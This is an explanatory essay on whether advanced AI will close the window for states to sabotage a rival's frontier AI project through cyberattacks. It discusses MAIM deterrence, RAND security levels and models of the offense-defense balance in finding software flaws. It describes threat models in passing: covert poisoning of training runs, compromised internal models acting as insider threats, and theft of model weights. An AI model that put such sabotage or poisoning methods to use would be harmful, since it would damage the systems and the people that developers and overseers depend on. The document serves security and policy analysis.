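# Does AI make a leading state's AI project harder to sabotage by cyberattack?

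## What is cyber sabotage of an AI project, and what decides whether it works?

Cyber sabotage means using access to an organization's computers to damage, delay or corrupt its work. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Since 2025, some strategists have expected states to use similar methods against one another's artificial intelligence (AI) projects in a race toward superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. The leading state might gain a lasting advantage over all the others. A trailing rival would then have a strong reason to break into the leader's computers and set its project back, and that threat might persuade the leader not to race at all.

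People disagree about whether the threat will last. As the leader's AI approaches human skill, it may repair and guard the project's systems so well that sabotage is no longer feasible (the closing-window argument). But the same advances may help the attacker more than the leader. Much depends on which part of the project an attacker can reach and how fast the leader can repair it.

### The parts of an AI project

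A frontier AI project, which builds the most capable models of its day, needs data centers, buildings full of specialized chips with the power supply and cooling to keep them running. Engineers train a model on those chips by feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US policy research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The finished product is the weights, a set of files measured in terabytes and small enough to fit on a few disks.

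Weights exist in several copies. Engineers save one at intervals during training so that a crash doesn't lose the whole run. Besides the training cluster, RAND lists research environments, the company's internal systems, its public service and the premises of outside customers as places where finished models are kept. Thiergart (2025) says in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and models, that some weights were still on researchers' laptops that year.

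An AI project has a great deal of software around its model weights. Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading AI companies have up to billions of lines of code. Training data often come from the public web or commercial suppliers, so strangers write much of what goes into a model.

The project also includes its staff and what they know. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the techniques behind AI progress are in code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

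Companies also use AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, in their own research. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, notes that some internal models run without the usual safeguards and some have access to the systems that train other models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), treats a compromised model as a form of insider threat.

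### Spying, theft and sabotage

Security engineers sort attacks by what the victim loses: confidentiality (outsiders learn a secret), integrity (someone alters data or programs) or availability (the system stops working). Spying and theft breach confidentiality. A rival that copies the model's weights gains a working model, but the leader still has its own, so theft narrows the lead without slowing the leader's project.

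Sabotage attacks integrity or availability, either covertly or openly. Covert degradation makes small, hidden changes, for instance to training data, that leave the project with a worse model. Open disruption visibly shuts something down, such as a data center's cooling, so engineers notice and start repairs at once. Covert degradation continues until someone finds it, but the attacker may never know how well it worked, and a victim who blames bad luck will not learn that racing invites sabotage.

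In practice, all of these begin with someone gaining unauthorized access. Spying also helps attackers prepare for sabotage. Thiergart warns that a company whose technical secrets have leaked is open to better-informed attacks.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea that sabotage could keep the peace comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. They named their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state that makes a bid for AI dominance threatens its peers whether it keeps control of the resulting AI or loses it, so rivals will disable the project before it is finished. Since every state can foresee this, none should expect such a bid to succeed.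 Because they think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, they present MAIM as a description of the current situation as well as a policy.

Their escalation ladder has five rungs:

1. Espionage against developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattack on data centers or the power plants that feed them, or the deletion of code.
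4. Kinetic (physical) attack on the same sites.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The second rung includes the theft of weights, though by the distinction above that is not sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they urge states to build up their cyber options to avoid them. They argue for the covert rung partly because training is unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so a disappointing model does not prove foul play. They also want rivals to agree not to fortify their data centers, on the model of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defenses. The proposal therefore depends heavily on rungs two and three, and on AI projects staying open to attack.

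The leader can also try to deter sabotage by threatening to punish the saboteur. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find no clear US government commitment to protect privately owned AI systems, and no stated consequences for attacking them. They add that US agencies usually work out who was behind a major cyber operation, but that proof that will convince the public is harder to get. A rival might reasonably conclude that it would face few consequences for an attempt.

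### How attackers get in

A flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. Heartbleed, for example, was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites use to encrypt their traffic. It let a stranger read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords. An exploit is a working method of taking advantage of a flaw. For Heartbleed, the exploit was a specially crafted request that retrieved those fragments.

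Attackers reportedly used the Heartbleed flaw for months before its public disclosure in 2014. During that time it was a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. A patch, the corrected version of the program, protects only the machines that run it, and RAND recounts that many systems stayed exposed long after Heartbleed's patch was available. The patch delay is the time from when a defender discovers a flaw to when the fix is running on the machines that matter. It can last years. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, and a patch for that flaw had existed for more than two years.

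The attack surface is every point where an outsider can send something into a system or influence it. Every website running the faulty version of OpenSSL had one such point open to the whole internet. Hardening means fixing flaws and closing access points that nobody needs. The owner of such a site could have installed the patch or switched off the little-used feature that contained the flaw. Security specialists often prefer to close access points, because another flaw usually follows. OpenSSL's maintainers, for example, reported 21 high-severity flaws over nine years.

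The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, relative to what a defender must spend to prevent it. The defender has to worry about every way in, because the attacker needs only one. Frequent updates help the defender by shortening the useful life of any exploit. A browser such as Chrome gets them, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that power and water systems can go unpatched for years or even decades. The balance therefore differs between systems, and a single AI project contains both frequently and rarely updated ones.

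Exploit prices can also mislead. In RAND's example, a Chrome exploit costs $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that uses it in many operations pays far less per operation. Many intrusions don't need a software flaw. The same study lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees, tampering with equipment and staging armed break-ins. Strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another.

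### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly compare defenses using the scale from that study, which defines each security level (SL) by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | What a system at this level should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
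| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which the top states can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, of which there are only a handful |

RAND's requirements rise steeply, from two independent layers of defense at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A system at any of the first four levels can "likely" stop the attackers it is meant to stop, but an SL5 system need only plausibly be able to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible to achieve. Some of the experts it consulted thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

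AI companies have been well below that. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group, the SL5 Task Force, gave a personal estimate that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, as the companies publish no ratings. About a year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at SL3. By then Anthropic had adopted some measures associated with SL4, such as letting only approved programs run. The latest assessment, a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026, drew on security reviews and two people familiar with the matter, and placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). On these accounts, a state that wants to get into a leading AI company today probably can.

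The task force's standard for SL5 is still a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026). In it, Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time and up to $1 billion. They would cut the project's network off from the outside world and keep the weights in still more isolated enclaves, where only approved code can run. They aim to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and they start with whatever takes longest to build. The draft does not yet have a solution for attacks that may be hidden in incoming training data, because the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated opponent.

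RAND designed this scale for the theft of weights and expressly set integrity and availability aside, so it is an incomplete measure of protection against sabotage. Many of the same measures help against both, since a saboteur also has to get in. But a physical cap on how much data can leave an enclave, though an excellent defense against someone stealing terabytes, wouldn't stop someone from sending in a small, harmful change. The draft standard does cover confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with models, proposes separate integrity protections to match SL4 and SL5. Until companies adopt something similar, an SL3 rating is a fairly good guide to a rival's chance of getting in but a weaker guide to what the rival could break.

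### Breaking in, doing damage, causing delay

Arguments about sabotage often treat a successful intrusion as a successful attack. In April 2026, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes, an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. That is a serious lapse, but being able to use a model is a long way from being able to alter its weights or stop a training run. And damage, when it happens, still has to cost the project enough time to matter. The chance of success is a product of three chances:

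P(success) = P(access) × P(damage, given access) × P(enough delay, given damage)

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 90% chance of breaking in, a 60% chance of then doing real damage, and a 30% chance of that damage setting the project back far enough. The attack would work only about 16% of the time, even though the break-in is very likely.

Hardening lowers the first term, and checks on who may change what lower the second. The third depends on how long recovery takes, which varies enormously across the parts of the project. Engineers can restore deleted code from a saved copy, perhaps within hours. If someone has been corrupting a training run for six weeks, the engineers lose those six weeks, plus the time it takes to find the last clean copy. Large electrical transformers can take years to replace.

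How long a delay sabotage must cause to work depends on the size of the lead and the speed of the race. A three-week interruption hardly matters to a project that is a year ahead. It matters much more during what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research and design their own successors. If that made progress ten times faster, a project that lost a month would lose as much progress as it would normally make in ten. Thiergart fears that a leader sabotaged at that moment might never catch up, but says nobody knows whether recovery would take days, weeks or months.

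A rival can also try more than once. If each attempt had a 16% chance of success and the attempts were independent, four would give it about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defender who catches the first one can close the route it used, and an attacker who isn't caught knows the way in.

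## Why might the chance to sabotage a rival close as its AI improves?

A leader's engineers keep fixing flaws in its defenses between attempted attacks, and in an AI project they can use the project's own models to help. The closing-window argument is that these models will eventually keep out even the best state hackers, just when rivals most want to get in.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that sabotage might become harder as a rival's AI improves, which would be a problem for MAIM. A project close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of mental work, might use so many AIs to fix bugs that it could resist even top-priority operations by well-resourced states. Tighter physical security and AI-assisted monitoring would also help, and covert sabotage might become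 "increasingly infeasible". They hedge all these claims, and say elsewhere in the paper that nobody can reliably avert sabotage at present and that the outcome depends on a still unknown balance between offense and defense.

### The premises

A rival's alarm should grow as the leader's AI improves. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), national security officials may increasingly worry about a decisive strategic advantage, a position so strong that one state can get its way indefinitely, even if nobody can tell whether AI could provide one. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney points out that the gap between the two states matters more than the level either has reached. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) A rival has little to fear if it expects to stay close behind, but much more if the leader is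 about to automate AI research, because a lead of a few months could then become a very large difference in capability.

Governments may be slow to see the threat from a rival's AI. A commenter on Delaney's earlier essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* (2025) expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with its military uses emerging gradually. That would help the leading state, because a rival that became alarmed late would have less time to sabotage its project.

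The second premise is that the abilities that alarm the rival also protect the project. A near-AGI system is an AI that does most cognitive work, including software security and AI research, about as well as skilled people. It can find a flaw in a program, then write and test the fix. It can also search network records for signs of an intruder, and the project can run thousands of copies at once. But the same AI can find flaws for an attacker, so this premise holds only if defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this balance is especially important between great powers, because neither can simply outspend the other.

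The argument also assumes that the leader gets to use the new AI on its own systems first. A company has its newest model before anyone else does, and Delaney expects developers to start keeping their best models internal for longer. During that time the leader's engineers can search their own code for flaws with a tool that the rival doesn't have. If the rival stole the model's weights, it could search for the same flaws, and the leader would lose this advantage at once. The leader might also choose not to use the model this way, because computing power used for security isn't available for research, and a company in a race may put off the repairs.

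Even if all three premises are true, sabotage could still work if a frightened rival can act before the repairs are finished.

### Three clocks

Three quantities describe the timing:

- **S** is the date on which the rival decides that the project is intolerable.
- **R** is the time the rival then needs to gain access and prepare an attack.
- **H** is the date on which the project is effectively hardened, meaning that this rival can no longer do it serious damage through its computers.

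Sabotage is possible only if the rival is ready before the project is hardened:

S + R < H

Suppose a rival's government decides on April 1, 2027 that it cannot let the leader's project continue. Starting from nothing, its hackers need nine months to find a way in, learn how the systems work and prepare an attack that would do lasting harm, so they are ready on January 1, 2028. But the leader's AI finished hardening the project on October 1, 2027, so the attack comes three months too late.

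Now suppose the same hackers broke in during 2025 and have kept their access secret since. They need only two weeks to prepare, so they are ready on April 15, 2027, five and a half months before the project is hardened. Sabotage is possible in this case, even though the rival became alarmed on the same day as before and the leader defended itself just as fast.

This is probably the best reply to the closing-window argument, because R is the only clock the rival controls, and the rival can do most of the preparation years before it has any reason to attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a response to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that part of a military cyber command's job is preparing to disrupt a rival's technology, even when little is at stake, so these commands will need little excuse to develop attacks on AI data centers.

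Hidden access doesn't last forever, though. Companies replace equipment, change passwords and move their work to new data centers, and hardening includes looking for intruders already inside. An intruder who got in during 2025 may have learned about a network that the project no longer uses. R is near zero only if the access survives until the rival wants to use it, and the rival may not know whether it has survived until it tries.

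Access is also only part of the preparation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars involving states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a large effect. They think even a well-resourced state would find it harder to do severe damage to a chosen target than to do smaller, less specific damage. A state could therefore have had access to a project for years and still need months to prepare an attack that would seriously damage it.

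H differs for each rival. A project might shut out Russia one year and China two years later, or never shut out China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that deterrence can become unstable even if only some rivals lose the option of sabotage, since those states may see few other ways to protect themselves. H also differs between parts of the project, and will probably come later for the power supply than for the training software.

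Securing a project can also change how soon China would want to sabotage it. Delaney's review gives theft as one reason China might not resort to sabotage at all, because if it can keep stealing the leader's weights, it may never fall far behind. A leader that makes theft impossible removes that alternative, and China may then decide sooner that the project is intolerable. But Delaney also mentions that protecting a project against attack takes time, effort and money, and China could use that time to catch up, which would give it less to fear.

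### How soon hardening might come

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects the relevant AI very soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human research team in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

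Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters calculated from this that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then projected the trend in several ways, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher anywhere from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

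None of those dates is H. An AI that can do all of a company's research can presumably also find and fix flaws, but someone still has to install the fixes and replace equipment that can't be patched. Lifland and colleagues themselves think that if a company builds such an AI soon, Chinese spies could probably get hold of the method for training it, and possibly its weights too. If they are right, the company will have the AI before the project is secure.

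Existing security plans would take even longer. If the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, a project could be worth sabotaging for a year or two before it can have the defenses that the SL5 Task Force plans for 2028 or 2029. To prevent that gap, AI would have to do much of the security work far faster than the task force's human engineers expect to.

A rival can't plan around these forecasts with much confidence either, because they change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, had moved his expected date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Later that year Kokotajlo gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and the forecast of a likely arrival in 2027 came less than three months after that. A rival that needs nine months to prepare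 an attack has good reason to start now, because the estimate can move by a year in a single quarter.

### Whether a rival could react in time

Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals will have enough warning to act. They most want states to draw a line at an intelligence recursion, when AI systems take over AI research completely. They say most projections put the time from there to superintelligence at months to years, which gives rivals plenty of time to disrupt the project.

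If the closing-window argument is right, the rival has only until the project is hardened, which could be well before superintelligence. Suppose recursive self-improvement takes a year, and the AIs finish hardening the project's software after four months. The rival then has four months. It may have even less, because an AI able to take over AI research was probably very good at software security some time earlier, so the leader could have started the repairs before the recursion began.

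In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that a state which waits for a recursion is reacting as late as it can. The change may also be hard to see, because today's models already speed up AI research and each new one speeds it up a little more. A leader can therefore approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at things a foreign government can monitor, such as advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in data centers. This would bring S forward, perhaps by years, but it would also mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, at least for a while.

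Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line can deter states without being precise. No rival has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. They also expect inspections to make earlier lines enforceable. Abecassis sees this part of MAIM as circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to accept inspections, but a rival needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

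Even an early enough attack may not achieve enough. MAIM's cyberattacks are meant to work through deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, rather than deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation. Abecassis thinks they would usually only cause delay. Engineers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese sides regularly sabotage each other in secret, and both keep going at a slower pace. Abecassis admits that this is a small sample, but had not yet seen a game in which even physical strikes stopped AI development.

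If sabotage only causes delay, losing the chance to attack is worse for the rival, because it has to keep attacking and each attempt brings it closer to H. A successful attack might also postpone H by holding back the AI that the leader needs for its repairs. But some sabotage doesn't depend on delay. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in a training run, or just claim to have, which might make the United States afraid to trust its own models with military work.

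In another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, researchers at RAND argue that a leader that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state must divert money and people from research to defense. They add that if the state also refuses to negotiate, it reveals its intentions, and rivals can then justify stronger measures. But the first point assumes that hardening takes a lot of money and staff. If near-AGI systems can do most of it with little of either, the leader hardly slows down.

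### Whether the leader should harden its project

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, doubt that the chance to sabotage a rival will disappear on its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that security good enough to keep out a superpower is implausible and would be very costly. Hendrycks and Khoja add that frontier data centers are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. A powerful state could also cut off the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all of this in the near term, they say, would make it much less competitive.

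Hendrycks and Khoja also think that leading states should avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Their model is the 1972 missile-defense treaty, which left the United States and the Soviet Union each sure of being able to hit the other. By analogy, a state that makes its AI project impossible to sabotage looks as if it is preparing to dominate everyone else, and rivals may respond accordingly. One defender of MAIM, in a reader comment on an essay by two of its critics, says that states should preserve their mutual vulnerability even as the technology changes, for example by agreeing to keep their computing power centralized.

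This is a weaker position than the one MAIM began with. Deterrence works without anyone's consent if AI projects are easy to sabotage whatever their owners do. But if the leader could protect its project and has to choose not to, deterrence depends on the restraint of the state that would gain most from breaking the agreement. The superpowers did agree to limit their missile defenses in 1972, but each could watch for the other's defenses from space, whereas software repairs are much harder to see.

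In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, published in April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney describe hardening as deterrence by denial aimed at the saboteur, because a rival that isn't confident of success can't make a credible threat. They say the United States could combine hardening with a promise of massive retaliation and keep its progress secret, so that China wouldn't know where or when to strike. They call this strategy risky, but say it isn't obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements and keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory. On retaliation, they cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Gekker and colleagues favor a more modest version of retaliation, with a short, deliberately vague public warning and a detailed plan that stays mostly classified. The responses they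 mention include sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

In the later review, Delaney advises that people who would rather see the US race than live under MAIM should want it to harden data centers early and prepare to spread training across many sites. Delaney says people who prefer MAIM should want the US not to pursue SL5. Without SL5, rivals could see more of what the project is doing and their cyberattacks would work better, so they would be less likely to turn to missiles. A project at SL4 would still keep out most attackers other than the few top states that MAIM relies on. But those states could also steal the weights, so the leader would give up much of its lead as well as its protection against sabotage.

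Delaney doubts that MAIM describes what will happen. In the review, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China will expect superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, Delaney sees a 60% chance that it will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, Delaney sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is therefore about 25%. The attacks in this estimate include missile strikes and assassinations, so the chance that cyber sabotage alone would be enough must be lower.

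Other strategists think hardening would make conflict less likely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the whole American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that it can survive an attack and nobody has much reason to launch one. They too draw on the Cold War. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the great powers, instead of threats of preventive war.

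The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides. Limits on missile defense left each superpower exposed to retaliation. Submarines and hardened silos protected the weapons each would retaliate with, so neither superpower had to fire first for fear of losing them. Whether a hardened AI project is more like a missile shield or a submarine depends on what the leader does with it. Spare data centers and saved copies of models let a project recover from an attack without hiding anything, and should worry rivals relatively little. Cutting the project off from the outside world protects it better, but rivals can no longer see whether a recursion has begun.

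### Whether a closing window invites an early attack

A rival that expects to lose the option of sabotage may want to use it while it can. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation for this in 1995. War is wasteful, so two rational states should usually prefer a deal that reflects their relative strength. For example, if one would win a war 80% of the time, the other could hand over about 80% of what they would have fought over. One reason such deals fail is that a state can't always commit to keeping them. Delaney applied this to AI in September 2025. A leading state might sincerely promise never to use superintelligence against its neighbors, but once it had a decisive advantage, nobody could make it keep its word. Delaney thinks a state that develops superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain such an advantage. A reader who had looked into the question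 replied that the chance was below 10%, largely because nuclear arsenals are hard to neutralize.

Some invented numbers show how the closing window matters. Suppose that a rival sees a 30% chance that the leader's project will lead to its own domination, which it counts as a loss of 100. Attacking costs it 10 in retaliation and the risk of escalation, and an attack now would stop a dangerous project half the time. The rival can also wait until it knows whether the project is dangerous, and attack only if it is. Its expected losses are:

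| If the rival waits, its attack will | Loss from attacking now | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| work as well as it would today (50%) | 25 | 18 |
| probably fail (10% chance of success) | 25 | 30 |

If the window stays open, the rival does better to wait, because there is a 70% chance that it won't need to attack at all. If the window is closing, it does better to attack now, even though the project is probably harmless. The threat of retaliation can make waiting better even then. If the attack itself brings a loss of 20 instead of 10, the rival loses 35 in total by attacking now and 33 by waiting. But a covert cyberattack that is hard to trace might bring a loss of only 2, and then the rival loses 17 in total by attacking now and about 28 by waiting. So if a closing window leads to early attacks, the first ones will probably be covert.

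Poor information adds to the pressure, as Jason Ross Arnold describes in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough can wait for better evidence and risk being dominated, or attack and risk an unnecessary war. Each side knows that the other faces the same choice, so each may want to attack first. Arnold doubts that intelligence agencies can judge a rival's progress well enough to avoid this. He gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead states to escalate early or by mistake, but they say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also think that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it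 lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models.

All of this assumes that governments believe in the danger. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt a state to go to war over AGI. The newsletter Import AI, reporting on RAND's research into the question, wrote that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. In 2025, Abecassis asked why there was no visible sabotage yet beyond export controls. Governments may not yet have taken superintelligence seriously enough, or any sabotage may have been covert and gone unnoticed.

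Instead of attacking now or waiting unprepared, a rival can break in early, stay hidden and do nothing. With R close to zero, it can then wait for better evidence, so secret access may make an early attack less likely. But this holds only while the access is safe from discovery. If the rival learns that the leader is about to search its whole network with a much better model, it may have only days to decide whether to attack before it loses access.

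## In theory, does AI help those who find flaws or those who fix them?

The closing-window argument works only if AI helps the leader fix flaws more than it helps a rival find them. Better AI doesn't guarantee that, because it makes both sides faster.

### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more. For software flaws, they found that equal increases in investment help the attacker at first and the defender later.

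In their model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it. On average, the attacker ends up with this many zero-days:

zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker ends up with |
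|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 16 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 80 | 16 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When each side finds only a few of a program's flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. Once each side finds more than half, the defender has already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds, and more effort on both sides leaves the attacker with fewer usable flaws. Better AI has the same effect as more effort, so the same advance could help the attacker in a program that defenders have hardly searched and the defender in one they have searched thoroughly.

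A land war can follow the same pattern. France's Maginot Line of fortifications didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that with twice the resources on both sides, the defense would plausibly have done much better. A border has a fixed length, so a defender that keeps building eventually covers all of it. In missile defense, however, adding missiles on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because the defender probably can't fill the sky with interceptors. If the defender fires one interceptor at every missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of success, an attack with 10 missiles gets one through on average, and an attack with 100 gets 10 through.

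The defender's eventual advantage therefore depends on the number of flaws being limited. If a program had a million flaws and each side found a thousand, the attacker could still use 999 of its thousand. In 2005 Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so defenders gain little by looking for flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, that holds at low levels of effort but not at high ones.

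### Few flaws or many

Fixing a flaw takes away a meaningful share of the rival's options only if flaws are sparse. Researchers can't count undiscovered flaws, but they can estimate the total from how often two parties find the same one. Suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws in some software in a year, including 5.7% of the flaws an attacker had secretly collected. If both were searching at random, the defenders' 1,000 would be about 5.7% of all the flaws in the software, so there would be roughly 17,500 in total.

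The figure of 5.7% comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart. It is roughly the share of a given stockpile that outsiders had found after a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Ablon and Bogart had access to more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still unknown to the public, Federal Times reported. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years, but a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017). The rediscovery rate depends on how long one waits. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) puts it at under 1% after 90 days and about 40% after 14 years in RAND's data, with estimates from public code in between.

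These figures suggest that flaws are dense, but the evidence is limited. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a conference presentation by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, acknowledges how little public research on zero-days exists. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's collection was small and perhaps unusual. RAND also measured how often flaws became public, which may differ from how often rival intelligence agencies find them in secret. Brown, whose company Exodus had supplied a zero-day to a law enforcement customer, told Motherboard that zero-days last closer to one year on average, and three at most.

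Another possible reason attackers and defenders rarely find the same flaws is that they look for different things. RAND gives this as part of the explanation, and *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* cites research showing that the flaws attackers exploit differ systematically from those that paid bug hunters report. If so, attackers may be choosing from far fewer flaws than the simple calculation suggests, and a defender who searched the way attackers do might find most of those flaws.

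All these estimates come from before capable AI, which may make the two sides' discoveries more alike. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools might find more of the same flaws than people do, which would favor the defender. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) imagines a defender's AI that finds a million flaws and attack techniques, and a weaker attacker's AI that finds a thousand. The attacker needs only one that the defender missed. If both find them at random, the attacker has a 63% chance of having one even when the defender's million are 99.9% of all that exist. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one can find, the attacker has none that the defender missed. A leader could get some idea of which case is closer to the truth by running its best model and a weaker one on its own code, and checking whether the weaker one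 finds anything the best one missed.

Programmers also keep adding flaws as they write code. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) treats the undiscovered flaws in a system as a pool that new code refills. Steady searching would eventually empty the pool if nobody added flaws, but when new code keeps adding them, the pool settles at the size where flaws are found as fast as they are added. For example, if a project adds 100 flaws a month and finds 5% of the remaining ones each month, the pool settles at 2,000. If AI raises the 5% to 50%, the pool shrinks to 200. But if AI also lets the project write ten times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, the pool goes back to 2,000. A project in a race probably changes its code constantly, so it needs AI that adds fewer flaws as well as AI that finds them.

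Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove a related result in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. The paper is about attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts, but the mathematics applies to any list of weaknesses. Suppose a system has 1,000 weaknesses, and each round of testing has at least a 5% chance of finding any given one that is still open. If repairs work and later updates don't undo them, there is at least a 99% chance that no weaknesses remain after 231 rounds. With a million weaknesses it takes only 369 rounds, although keeping the chance at 5% in such a large system would presumably require far more testing in each round. If new weaknesses keep appearing, the defender can eventually fix each one and still always have another open for a persistent attacker to look for.

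### What each side has in its favor

Lohn collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do, then asked how AI would change each.

Defenders control the network they protect. They decide which machines connect to each other, who has access to what, and which software to use, and they can check a program before exposing it to attackers. They can also monitor the network and use as much computing power on it as they can afford. A defender can easily have a large AI model scan a gigabyte of software for flaws. An intruder inside the network can't do the same without using the victim's computers or sending a lot of data out, and either could reveal the intrusion. This scanning advantage doesn't extend to open-source software, which attackers can study on their own computers.

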